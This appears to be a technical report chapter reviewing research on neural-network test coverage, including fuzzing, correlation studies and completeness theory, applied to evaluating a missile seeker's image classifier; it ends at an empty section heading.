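Fuzzing is an established way to find bugs in ordinary software. A fuzzer is a program that randomly changes existing inputs and runs the software on the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a changed input for further mutation if it makes the software run code that no earlier input had reached. Small random changes can therefore build up into an unusual input that a single random guess would almost never produce.

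Odena and Goodfellow (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks in *TensorFuzz*. They rejected neuron coverage as too easy to complete. Their fuzzer keeps an input if its activations are more than a set distance from those of every input already in the pool. They often recorded activations from only the final layer or the one before it. The fuzzer saves an input as a failure if the output shows the kind of fault the tester is looking for.

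The first experiment used a digit classifier trained with deliberately careless arithmetic. None of the standard images triggered a numerical error, but in each of ten runs the fuzzer found an image that did. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

The other image experiment is closer to the missile's situation. Odena and Goodfellow cut a classifier's numbers from 32 bits to 16, as an engineer might to fit it onto a small processor. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 standard test images. The fuzzer started from those images and found a disagreement for 70% of the ones it tried, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. If the pixels ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.4 would have been easy to see, but most of the digits would have remained readable.

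*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) compared six coverage measures as guides for a fuzzer, running it for 24 hours with each measure on each of seven networks. The fuzzer keeps a batch of altered images if the batch adds coverage. The table shows how many different error-causing images the fuzzer found with each measure.

| Guiding measure | Three small digit networks | Four larger networks |
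|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 14,500 | 5,000 |
| K-multisection | 2,400 | 32,200 |
| Neuron boundary | 12,700 | 36,300 |
| Strong neuron activation | 14,600 | 34,800 |
| Top-k | 10,300 | 39,200 |
| Bottom-k (the least active neurons) | 16,300 | 37,900 |

Neuron coverage did well on the small networks and badly on the larger ones. On ResNet-20, fuzzing guided by it found no errors. Coverage stopped rising after 24 batches, so the fuzzer kept making single, mild changes to images it already had. The k-multisection measure showed the opposite pattern, so a measure's success on one network doesn't reliably predict its value on another. The table ranks the measures only against each other, not against unguided mutation.

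*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists several successors to these tools, including DeepSmartFuzzer, which uses a tree search to choose a sequence of changes. Papers on fuzzing networks, such as *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), were still appearing in June 2026.

### What happened when researchers raised coverage on purpose

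Harel-Canada and colleagues asked whether a generated test set gets better as its neuron coverage rises. They started with two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that the network gets them wrong. To each method they added a regulariser, an extra term that rewards some desired property, in this case activity spread across many neurons. With the first method, known as Carlini-Wagner, the program looks for the change δ to an image that minimises

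α × (loss) + (size of δ) + λ × (unevenness, added up over the layers)

The loss is low when the network gets the altered image wrong, and α sets its weight. Unevenness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the layer's activations and an even distribution. If one neuron in a layer of four has all the activation, the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39. If two neurons share it equally, it is 0.69, and if all four do, it is zero. A large λ therefore pushes the program toward changes that activate idle neurons. The second method, projected gradient descent, searches for the most damaging alteration within a fixed limit on how much any pixel's value may change.

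At a threshold of 0.2, the regulariser raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value, but the effect depended on the threshold. On one version of the DAVE-2 steering network, average coverage rose by 10% at a threshold of 0 and fell by 16% at 0.75.

The study used eight networks: four that read digits, two that classify colour photographs and two that steer a car. Each test set began as 100 images spread evenly over the classes. By varying λ, the layer that the regulariser acted on and the settings of the two methods, the researchers produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. They then calculated how neuron coverage correlated with three qualities:

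- Defect detection was the share of images that the network got wrong.
- Naturalness came from two automatic scores that rely on a network trained on ordinary photographs. The Inception Score is high when each image clearly shows one thing and the set shows many different things. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far the altered images have moved from the originals.
- Output impartiality was the evenness of the network's predictions, −Σ p log p / log C, where p is the share of predictions for each class and C is the number of classes. It is 1 if every class gets an equal share and 0 if all predictions are the same.

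Each quality had 64 results. For defects and impartiality, there was one for each combination of eight networks, two methods and four thresholds. For naturalness, the researchers left out the digit networks and used both naturalness scores on the other four. They called a correlation of at least 0.7 strong.

| Quality | Strong positive link with coverage | Negative link of any strength |
|---|---|---|
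| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over output classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Both strong positive correlations for defects came from one digit-recognition network attacked with the Carlini-Wagner method, at coverage thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for the same test sets was −0.67. So a developer could have presented coverage as a good or a bad sign by choosing the threshold.

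The 33 negative results are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the correlations were small, and the 64 results are not independent because the four thresholds reuse the same images. The method also produces some of the effect itself, because the program has to trade off causing errors against spreading activity. On average, the network got 65% of the images wrong when λ was 0 and 35% at the highest λ. This is good evidence that optimizing for coverage detracts from finding errors, but it doesn't show whether a set of real photographs with higher coverage finds fewer errors.

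None of the 32 results for the Fréchet distance showed the hoped-for strong link between coverage and naturalness, so the evidence on naturalness is stronger for this measure than for the Inception Score. On one steering network, coverage and distance from the original images rose together, with a correlation of 0.97. However, more than half of the naturalness results for projected gradient descent were not statistically significant. Repeating the test for the seeker would also require a different score, because a network trained on ordinary photographs may be unreliable on infrared images.

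### Why the images stop resembling sensor data

A 64-by-64 image with 256 grey levels can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ forms. Almost all of them look like static and no camera will produce them, but the classifier can compute activations for any of them. To maximise a neuron's activation, an optimiser brightens the pixels that raise it and darkens those that lower it. For a neuron with weights of 2 and −3 on two neighbouring pixels, the best input is full brightness next to complete black. A lens spreads heat from a small source over several pixels and would rarely produce such a pattern, but nothing prevents the optimiser from generating it unless a tester adds a constraint.

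Constraints that look sensible can still fail. DeepTest's contrast change multiplies pixel values by up to 3, and the search may apply it twice. Two applications at the maximum turn any pixel above 28, on a scale of 0 to 255, white. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public code of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found that many road scenes had become completely white images that still carried their original steering labels.

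DeepHunter has stricter limits. It allows only one geometric change, such as a rotation, per image. It then lets a small share of the pixels change by any amount, or a larger share by a limited amount. But these pixel limits don't account for which pixels matter. If the small share were 2%, the fuzzer could change 81 pixels of a seeker image, enough to erase a distant 40-pixel tank.

The optimiser can also raise coverage by making different classes look alike. In one digit-recognition network, images of the digit 8 naturally activated the most neurons and images of 6 the fewest. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage at a threshold of 0.2 by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8s. The reported evenness of these predictions, 0.26, cannot be right, because a set with 45% of its predictions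 in one class scores at least 0.30. If tanks activated the most neurons in the seeker, the same process would give images of trucks and buses the features of tanks, and the tests would provide less evidence about how the seeker handles civilian vehicles.

Even when all the images are natural, a test set may reach a high coverage score with little variety. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a car whose network has one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. One photograph showing both covers both neurons, so the tests may never include a stop sign on an empty road.

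Two other groups have studied invalid inputs, meaning images outside the range the network is supposed to handle. Dola and colleagues used a generative model of the training data to recognise them, and Riccio and Tonella compared automatic checks with human judgement. A valid image can still have the wrong label. If heavy blurring makes a truck look like a tank, the result may still be a plausible infrared image, but a tool that keeps the label "truck" will report an error when the classifier outputs "tank".

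### The case for guided generation

Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, because naively raising it can sacrifice other qualities, but they do not call it useless. They recommend tools that optimize for errors, natural images and varied outputs together. They also stress that they found a lack of correlation and did not establish causation.

A generated image that exposes a real fault is useful regardless of the coverage figure. The *TensorFuzz* experiment found real disagreements between the two versions of the classifier, which neither the standard test images nor random search had revealed. Pei and colleagues also added 100 error-causing images from DeepXplore to the 60,000 training images for three digit-recognition networks. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images.

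For the seeker, a team could use a generator to search for images that cause failures and ask someone who knows infrared imagery to discard the impossible images. It could then try to reproduce the remaining failures with a real vehicle and camera. This would give the team a list of faults to fix. The team should keep the generated images in a separate set and calculate their coverage separately, so that they do not raise the coverage figure for images from the sensor.

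### Signs that a test set was built to raise the figure

Each of the following signs is a reason to ask how the images were made. None of them proves that a developer meant to mislead anyone, since a team looking for faults may use the same tools.

- Coverage is much lower for the camera images alone than for the whole set. The reviewer should ask for both figures.
- The score is exactly at or just above a contractual target. DeepXplore takes the desired coverage as a setting and stops when it gets there.
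- Thousands of images come from a few seeds. They may contain only a handful of vehicles and backgrounds.
- Almost every image adds to plain neuron coverage when the reviewer runs them in the order of their creation. Ordinary photographs soon stop adding much, but DeepTest's search discards any image that adds nothing.
- The score is high at the reported threshold and unremarkable at others, or the team left out layers that are hard to activate.
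- The labels are evenly spread over the classes, but the classifier's answers pile up in one class. A badly trained classifier could cause this too, so the reviewer should compare its answers on camera images.
- Boundary coverage is far higher than for field images on the same network. In the *DeepHunter* experiments, fuzzing raised its average from 0.4% to 10.8%, because altered images push neurons outside their training ranges.
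- Many images have large areas of pure black or white, or fine speckle that the camera does not produce. A random sample of a hundred images is usually enough to notice this if it is common.

A developer can hide some of these signs by shuffling the files or balancing the classes afterwards. The origin of the images is harder to hide if the contract requires a record for each one, listing either the camera and flight that produced it or the seed, tool and settings that generated it.

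## Checking whether coverage predicts fault detection

A coverage figure is useful evidence of thorough testing only if test sets with higher coverage tend to find more faults. Since 2019, researchers have checked this for neural networks much as Inozemtseva and Holmes did for Java programs. Among ordinary test sets of equal size, coverage has predicted faults poorly or not at all. It is more useful for identifying test sets with very little variety. Many of the more favourable results come from comparing sets of different sizes, or from counting only deliberately altered inputs as faults.

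### How a correlation study works

The researcher draws many test sets from a large pool of labelled images, runs each set through the network, and records the set's coverage and the number of faults it exposes. The researcher then calculates the rank correlation between coverage and fault count, which is positive if sets with higher coverage tend to expose more faults.

The size of the sets can create a correlation by itself. Suppose the seeker's classifier gets about one image in ten wrong, and a researcher draws four test sets of each of three sizes, with these invented results:

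| Images per set | Coverage of the four sets | Wrong answers, same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70%, 72%, 74%, 76% | 4, 7, 3, 6 |
| 200 | 82%, 83%, 85%, 86% | 22, 16, 25, 19 |
| 800 | 91%, 92%, 93%, 94% | 71, 90, 84, 77 |

Kendall's τ between coverage and fault detection is 0.73 across all twelve sets, but exactly zero within each row. As with code, the overall correlation arises because larger sets score higher on both measures. These results would not help a team limited to 200 images decide which 200 to choose.

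Chen, Gopinath and colleagues objected to fixing test suite size in studies of code, because developers do not write tests to reach a set number. The objection is weaker here because a team testing the seeker usually knows roughly how many labelled images it can afford and has to decide which ones to collect.

Choosing a coverage measure's settings after seeing the failures can also produce a misleading correlation. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that coverage of the same test sets could correlate positively or negatively with errors, depending on the threshold. A researcher who tries twenty thresholds and reports the best one has fitted the measure to those failures, and the correlation may disappear on new ones. In a fair study, researchers fix the settings before seeing the failures or confirm the result on failures they didn't use to choose the settings.

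### What counts as a fault

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake at some place in the code that a programmer can find and correct. A neural network has no equivalent place, so researchers have counted several things as faults.

| What researchers count | How they find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Run ordinary images and compare the answers with the labels | Many errors may have one cause |
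| Clusters of failures | Group natural errors that look alike | The count depends on the grouping method |
| Adversarial examples | Alter inputs until the network gets them wrong | The inputs may never occur in use |
| Seeded mutants | Introduce deliberate mistakes and see whether the tests detect them | The mistakes may not resemble real ones |

Counting clusters of errors instead of individual errors can reverse a comparison between test sets. If one test set contains 40 images of the same bus and the seeker labels them all "tank", it exposes 40 natural errors but perhaps only one cluster. A second set that exposes ten unrelated errors has fewer errors but more clusters. Kim and colleagues point out that developers also regard mistakes in the training code and badly chosen training settings as faults, which studies of coverage have mostly ignored.

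All of these counts also give every error the same weight. If the seeker labels a bus "tank", the missile may attack civilians, whereas if it labels a tank "background", the missile may only be wasted. A coverage measure could predict the total number of errors well and still be useless for predicting how often the seeker mistakes civilian vehicles for targets.

### Adversarial examples and random noise

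Researchers who propose a coverage measure often test it by adding adversarial examples to an ordinary test set. They take a rise in coverage as evidence that the measure responds to faults, but coverage could also rise because the test set is larger or because the added inputs are unusual, whether or not the network gets them wrong.

Li and colleagues raised an early objection in a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). They found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's behaviour. If almost every region contains adversarial examples, reaching a new region does not make a test more likely to find one. They suggested that coverage-guided tools succeeded because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because of the coverage. They also found no strong link between coverage and the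 number of errors on natural images.

Ren and colleagues designed one of their experiments on language models to separate the effect of errors from the effect of unusual inputs. The design would work equally well for images:

1. They chose 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class.
2. They made a noisy version of each text by changing characters or words without changing the model's answer.
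3. They made an adversarial version of each text with similar kinds of changes, this time continuing until the answer was wrong.
4. They added the noisy texts to the originals and measured the rise in coverage, then did the same with the adversarial texts.

Both enlarged sets had 10,000 texts, so size could not explain a difference between them. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question left the answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong.

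Some models were decoder-only, such as Llama-2, and produce text one piece at a time. Others were encoder-only, such as BERT, or combined an encoder and a decoder, such as T5. Each cell below gives the rise in coverage in percentage points, first from noisy texts and then from adversarial texts. The last row is for causality-aware coverage, a newer measure.

| Measure | Decoder-only | Encoder-only | Combined |
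|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Neuron boundary | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Strong neuron activation | 21.8, 22.6 | 19.4, 20.1 | 20.6, 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

Harmless typing errors raised boundary coverage by about 20 points, and texts that made the model fail raised it by about the same amount. Without the first result, boundary coverage might have seemed very sensitive to faults.

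Ren and colleagues give the average advantage of adversarial over noisy texts as 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their discussion. The rounded values in their table average 0.23 percentage points. All three figures are tiny, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

The advantage was small but probably real. Over five repetitions, it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage could still rise. It was larger than average for neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 on the decoder-only models, where adversarial texts raised coverage about twice as much as noise did. This did not happen on the other two types of model, so a tester could not rely on it for a new model.

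### Natural errors grouped by cause

Most of a weapon's errors in the field will probably involve ordinary images, although an enemy may also try to deceive it. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied natural errors, kept test set size fixed, and grouped errors to try to avoid counting the same problem repeatedly. They used six networks trained on public images of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and everyday objects. The networks classified between 83% and 88% of test images correctly, which left plenty of errors to group.

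To estimate the number of distinct faults, the researchers collected the training and test images that each network misclassified. They described each image by its true class, its predicted class and 512 numbers taken from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ordinary photographs. A clustering program then grouped similar images, and each group counted as one fault. By this count, each network had between 85 and 187 faults.

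They checked the clusters by retraining. For each of the ten largest clusters on two networks, they added 85% of the cluster's images to the training data and tested the retrained network on the rest. It classified 67% of the held-back images correctly on one network and 69% on the other, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The gap is good evidence that images in a cluster tend to share a cause of error. Some of the improvement on other clusters probably comes from retraining itself, because the original network misclassified all of these images and a slightly different network would get some of them right.

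Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. With seven coverage measures and six networks, this gave 210 correlations between coverage and the number of faults found. They concluded that coverage and faults were not correlated.

On four of the networks, the 20 correlations for plain neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. Two were statistically significant, and about one would be by chance. The oddest result was for boundary coverage on LeNet-1, where the correlation with faults was −0.30 for sets of 100 images and 0.32 for sets of 200, both significant. Nothing about the measure explains why doubling the number of images should reverse the correlation. With 210 correlations, about ten should pass the usual test of significance even if no real link exists, so isolated significant results are weak evidence that coverage predicts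 fault detection.

With 60 test sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, so the study could have missed a weaker one. But a correlation that weak would be of little practical use, because most of the variation in the number of faults would be unrelated to coverage.

The researchers had better results with geometric diversity, which needs no access to the network under test. It treats each image's VGG-16 features as an arrow and measures the volume that the arrows span:

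G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

Here V is a table with one row of features for each image in the set S, and Vᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The determinant, det, gives the square of the volume. If two images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second image's features are instead (0.9, 0.1), the images are almost alike and G falls to 0.01.

On the same four networks, geometric diversity correlated positively with faults in all 20 cases, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.39. The correlation was far more consistent than for any coverage measure, but it was weak, since even a coefficient of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking of the test sets.

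The method may also favour geometric diversity because it uses VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to define the faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked a related problem, that diverse test sets might be linked with more faults simply because they reach more clusters of every kind. They clustered all the test images, including those the model got right, and found no positive and significant correlation between the number of these clusters in a test set and the number of faults. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. In preliminary work, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of wrong answers, so the advantage of diversity depends on counting faults by cluster.

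### Studies that compare networks or test generators

Some researchers have asked whether networks with high coverage are better. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers. They then retrained each one three times, adding adversarial examples from a different attack method each time, for a total of 100 networks. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

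For each of two public image collections, they ran the same standard test set through every network and compared coverage with robustness. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an image must change before the network's answer can change. The correlations for neuron coverage were between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks in which the images covered more neurons tended to be slightly less robust. Only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared on only one of the two collections.

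Test-set size cannot explain this result, because every network was given the same images. But the study does not show which of two test sets would find more faults in a single network. The result is more relevant to a programme office choosing between two classifiers. If the same images cover 90% of the neurons in one classifier and 80% in the other, the difference is no reason to prefer the first.

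Dong and colleagues also compared the change in coverage after adding the adversarial images with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any measure, and a negative one for top-k coverage on the colour photographs. This comparison did not hold the size of the image set fixed, because the attacks succeeded on 25% to 94% of images and some networks therefore received many more new images than others. The researchers note that a retrained network may differ considerably from the original. Retraining can change every weight, whereas correcting a line of code normally leaves the rest of a program unchanged.

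*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Shenao Yan and colleagues, 2020) compares coverage-guided test generation with gradient-based attacks, which calculate how to change an image to cause an error. The attacks were better at uncovering errors and at providing images for retraining. Zhou Yang and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 with a larger network and higher-resolution images, and reached the same conclusion.

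The replication also has a result in favour of coverage-guided tools. Retraining on images from the gradient-based attacks did not repair the errors those tools had found, so the two methods were finding different weaknesses. A team looking for faults in the seeker could have reason to run both, but neither experiment shows that a test set with a higher coverage score is more thorough.

### Are coverage and fault-finding different things?

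Kim and colleagues argue that many of these studies start from a mistaken expectation, because coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. In ordinary software, a test that crashes a program reveals a fault even if it runs little of the code, while a large set of routine tests may run most of the code and reveal no faults.

The same could happen with the seeker. Fifty images of trucks under netting at dusk might give low coverage but all produce wrong answers, while 5,000 clear images from many places might give high coverage but few wrong answers. The first set is better for exposing a known weakness, and the second for checking normal operation. The researchers think a good test set needs ordinary, borderline, extreme and adversarial cases.

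They make this argument against the way Yuan and colleagues evaluated Neural Coverage, the measure built from variances and covariances. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance that a good measure should score adversarial examples higher than the standard test set of 10,000 images, and the standard set higher than a set made by altering 1,000 of those images without changing the network's answers. Only Neural Coverage ranked the sets in this order, and Yuan and colleagues took this as evidence that it reflects how well a test set reveals faults.

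Kim and colleagues reply that the altered images could be valuable tests even though the network still classifies them correctly. The alterations bring the images closer to the point where the network's answer would change, so they may expose a fault after the next retraining. To check this, they made 101 faulty versions (mutants) of an image classifier by introducing the kinds of mistakes that developers make. The standard test set detected 44 of the mutants, and a set of altered images detected 46.

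A difference of two mutants out of 101 casts doubt on the assumption that altered images are clearly worse tests, though it does not show that they are better. Neural Coverage got credit because its results matched that assumption. The comparison may differ somewhat from the original, since Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 images, whereas Kim and colleagues describe altering the whole test set.

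They also tested their objection that noisy copies of 100 images may be no less diverse than 10,000 separate images. They compared the average pattern of activations in each set with that of the full test set, using a measure of difference that is zero for identical patterns. Copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full set by about 0.00006, and copies of 100 images from a single cluster by 0.011, nearly 200 times as much. So noisy copies of 100 random images were enough to reproduce the network's average activations. But an average is a poor measure of diversity, because it can stay the same when rare cases disappear. If one image in 10,000 shows a bus under netting, removing it would hardly change the average, but the seeker would no longer be tested on that case.

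A coverage measure that correlates poorly with faults may still describe how widely the tests exercised a network. That is little help to someone who cites a high figure as evidence of thorough testing, because that use depends on a link between coverage and faults. Kim and colleagues write that the main goal of a coverage criterion is a test set able to detect all or most faults, and they recommend judging measures on real or seeded faults.

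They also suggest building a series of test sets, each containing all of the one before, and measuring how much coverage changes. This avoids arguments about which set is better, since adding tests cannot make a set miss a fault it already detected. But it brings back the problem of size. A researcher would need a second series that grows by the same number of randomly chosen images, and would have to show that coverage predicts which series detects more faults.

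### Results in favour of coverage

Ren and colleagues obtained much better results when they tested whether coverage is higher for more varied inputs. They compared 5,000 different texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a small sample of those texts, one containing 5,000 copies and the other more. A good measure should score the different texts highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. This happened in 26 of 33 configurations for classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 when translation and summarising were included, though the paper's summary gives the total as 56.

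The most important comparison is between the two sets of 5,000, because they are the same size. On BERT, with a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage was 83.0% for the different texts and 65.7% for the copies. With a threshold of 0.25, it was 100% for both, so it did not distinguish the two sets.

To test whether coverage rises with the variety of classes, the researchers compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose at both steps in 30 of 33 configurations. The first rise shows little more than the effect of a larger set. The second step kept the size fixed and went from one class to two, which on BERT raised neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from 67.5% to 83.0%.

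These results seem to conflict with those of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who found no correlation between coverage and diversity. The test sets probably explain the difference. Random samples from the same pool are all about equally varied, so a measure has to detect small differences between them. Ren and colleagues compared sets that were extremely different by design. Coverage may therefore show that 5,000 seeker images are nearly all copies of a few scenes, but it may not be able to rank two reasonable test sets.

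They also found that coverage can help a program generate adversarial texts. From 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered versions with each method and counted how many changed the model's answer.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
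| All three together | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, while the introduction gives 3.35%. The table supports the first figure if it means percentage points, since the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% with random changes to 20.45%. That is a relative increase of 29%, which makes the gain look more impressive than either published figure does. No published result matches the 3.35%.

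Using plain neuron coverage turned up only 15 more adversarial texts than random changes did, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of 50. The gain from using all three measures is too large to attribute to chance. But calculating them added about 265 seconds, and the comparison gave each method the same number of texts, not the same amount of time. A random generator would need about 2,900 extra texts to find as many adversarial ones, so the better choice depends on whether it can produce and check them in less than that added time.

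Newer measures have also had some success. Causality-aware coverage, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats the connections between neurons as possible cause-and-effect links and measures the share that statistical tests can detect from the activations the test set produces. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, it ranked the sets by variety correctly every time and rose significantly more for adversarial than for noisy texts on all three types of model. However, 5,000 texts gave coverage of only 2% to 3%, and the extra rise from adversarial texts was at most half a percentage point.

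Xie and colleagues reported that neuron path coverage responds to natural errors and adversarial examples, and rises strongly when the predicted classes are evenly spread. Its settings came from the training data, not from known failures. But its response to added errors still needs to be compared with its response to an equal number of unusual inputs that the network gets right, which is the control that Ren and colleagues used. Ren and colleagues left neuron path coverage out of their comparison because it needs more access to the network than testers often have and does not suit models that generate text.

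Ming Yan, Junjie Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable overall conclusion in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2024, first circulated in 2020). After accounting for the size of the test set, they found some practical uses for existing measures. In particular, structural measures and measures of distance from the training data complemented each other. This supports using several measures together to choose further tests, but it does not give any one coverage percentage a fixed meaning.

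Dola and colleagues (2023) propose another measure, which is based on the test images and doesn't require looking inside the tested network. They train a second network, called a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The tester treats these numbers as features of the image, divides the values of each one into ranges, and measures how many combinations of ranges the test set contains, as with a covering array. According to Kim and colleagues, this kind of coverage correlates strongly with fault detection.

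It also resembles the second example in Manual 5000.101, which concerns combinations of features in the data. But the autoencoder's features have no names, so a missing combination might correspond to "hot engine, low sun" or to nothing a test team could recognise and photograph. Larger test sets will contain more combinations, so a programme that relied on the correlation would need to confirm it with sets of equal size.

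### From public image sets to a missile's camera

All of these experiments used public images or text, not data from a military sensor. The problem of test set size will still apply to the seeker, because it is a matter of arithmetic, and so will the danger of choosing settings after seeing the failures. The correlations may not carry over, because even a change of network design can reverse them. Dong and colleagues found that GoogLeNet-family networks often gave results opposite to those of other image classifiers.

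Military images also differ in how testers collect them. A camera in flight may record thousands of nearly identical frames of one vehicle. If a researcher draws frames at random, most test sets will contain the same few vehicles and flights, and the sets will look more independent than they are. Drawing whole flights would give a better test, but the programme would need many flights.

The seeker may also make errors less often than the networks in the study of natural errors, which got 12% to 17% of test images wrong. If it gets 2% wrong, a set of 500 images will contain about ten errors, and the count will usually vary between four and 16 by chance alone. Even a good measure could not predict such a count accurately. Geometric diversity would also need features suited to infrared images instead of those from VGG-16.

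A programme that wants to rely on coverage would therefore have to run its own study on the seeker's network and images. It should fix the settings first, compare test sets of equal size, and count failures by cause and seriousness. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 independent test sets, and more if the sets share images or flights. A programme with too few labelled images or failures for this cannot show that coverage predicts faults in its classifier, and the public studies give little reason to assume that it does.

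## Whether full coverage could show that nothing is left to find

Even if coverage were proven to correlate with fault detection, full coverage would not show that a test set had found every fault. Suppose the seeker's developers found that 99 out of every 100 test sets with full coverage expose a certain fault. Coverage would then predict detection of that fault very well. But the programme has only one test set, and if all its tests pass, either the fault is absent or the set is the one in a hundred that misses it.

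### What a claim of completeness needs

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, worked out when passing tests prove that a program has no errors. They defined two properties of an adequacy criterion. A criterion is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one test set that meets the criterion exposes it. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that meet it either all pass or all fail.

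To prove this, suppose a test set meets a valid and reliable criterion and passes, but the program has a fault. Because the criterion is valid, some other test set that meets it must fail. Because the criterion is reliable, every test set that meets it must then fail, including the one that passed. This is a contradiction, so the program has no fault.

The difficulty is showing that a criterion is reliable. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which running every statement, or even every path, was not enough to find every error.

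Weyuker and Ostrand later added to the theory the idea of a revealing subdomain, a group of inputs that the program handles either entirely correctly or entirely wrongly, so one test is enough to check the whole group. If the code for the missile's abort decision uses only whether "track lost" and "score too low" are true, each of the four combinations is such a group, and four tests, one for each, prove that the decision is right. A coverage measure for networks would support a claim of completeness if its goals divided the inputs into such groups.

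### A fault that full coverage misses

A very small network shows that full coverage can leave a fault unfound. Suppose a sensor gives a reading x between 0 and 1, and the weapon should engage only when x is above 0.6. The network has two neurons, G = ReLU(x) and H = ReLU(1 − x), and the weapon engages when G exceeds H, which happens whenever x is above 0.5. The weapon therefore engages wrongly for readings above 0.5 and up to 0.6, a tenth of the range.

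A tester tries five readings:

| x | G | H | Network's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | hold | hold |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | hold | hold |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | hold | hold |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | engage | engage |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | engage | engage |

All five tests pass. Neuron coverage is 100% at thresholds of 0 and 0.75, because each neuron reaches 0.9. If both neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training, k-multisection coverage with k = 5 is also 100%, because the tests reach all five sections of each neuron's range.

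Counting activation patterns would not reveal the fault. Every reading strictly between 0 and 1 switches both neurons on, so the right and wrong decisions share one pattern. The only other possible patterns occur at exactly 0, where G is off, and exactly 1, where H is off. If the tester adds those two readings, the test set covers every pattern the network can produce and all seven tests pass, but the fault remains.

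With k = 10, the criterion would catch this fault. Each section is then 0.1 wide, and a test set must include a reading in the faulty range to reach both G's section from 0.5 to 0.6 and H's section from 0.4 to 0.5. This works because the edges of the fault happen to line up with the edges of the sections. If the rule were "engage only above 0.52", a test at 0.55 would reach the same sections and pass. At least one section is certain to lie inside a faulty range only if the sections are at most half as wide as that range, and testers don't know the width of a fault they haven't found.

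Finer sections help even less when there are many inputs, because k-multisection coverage counts each neuron's sections separately. Suppose a network takes two readings, x and y, and has one neuron that tracks each. With k = 10, ten tests along the diagonal from (0.05, 0.05) to (0.95, 0.95) reach every section of both neurons. But they reach only ten of the 100 combinations of sections, so they miss a fault that occurs only when x is between 0.5 and 0.6 and y is between 0.2 and 0.3.

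Requiring every combination would fix this but soon becomes impossible. The seeker's images have 4,096 pixels, and even if a tester divided each pixel's range into just "dark" and "bright", there would be about 10¹²³³ combinations. Real infrared scenes vary in far fewer ways, but the tester would still need to know those ways and how finely to divide them.

More generally, coverage cannot show whether a network follows its rule, because the calculation does not use the rule. If the rule in this example were "engage only above 0.5", the same network would be correct on every input, and the same five tests would pass with the same 100% coverage.

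The same argument applies to every purely structural measure, including those for code. If a test set passes but leaves out at least one possible input, some rule for correct output agrees with the network on every tested input and disagrees on the missing one. Under that rule the network has a fault, but the test results and the coverage are unchanged. A structural criterion can therefore guarantee completeness for every possible rule only if it requires testing every input. Anyone who claims completeness with fewer tests has to justify an assumption about which faults are possible.

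### Four features that networks lack

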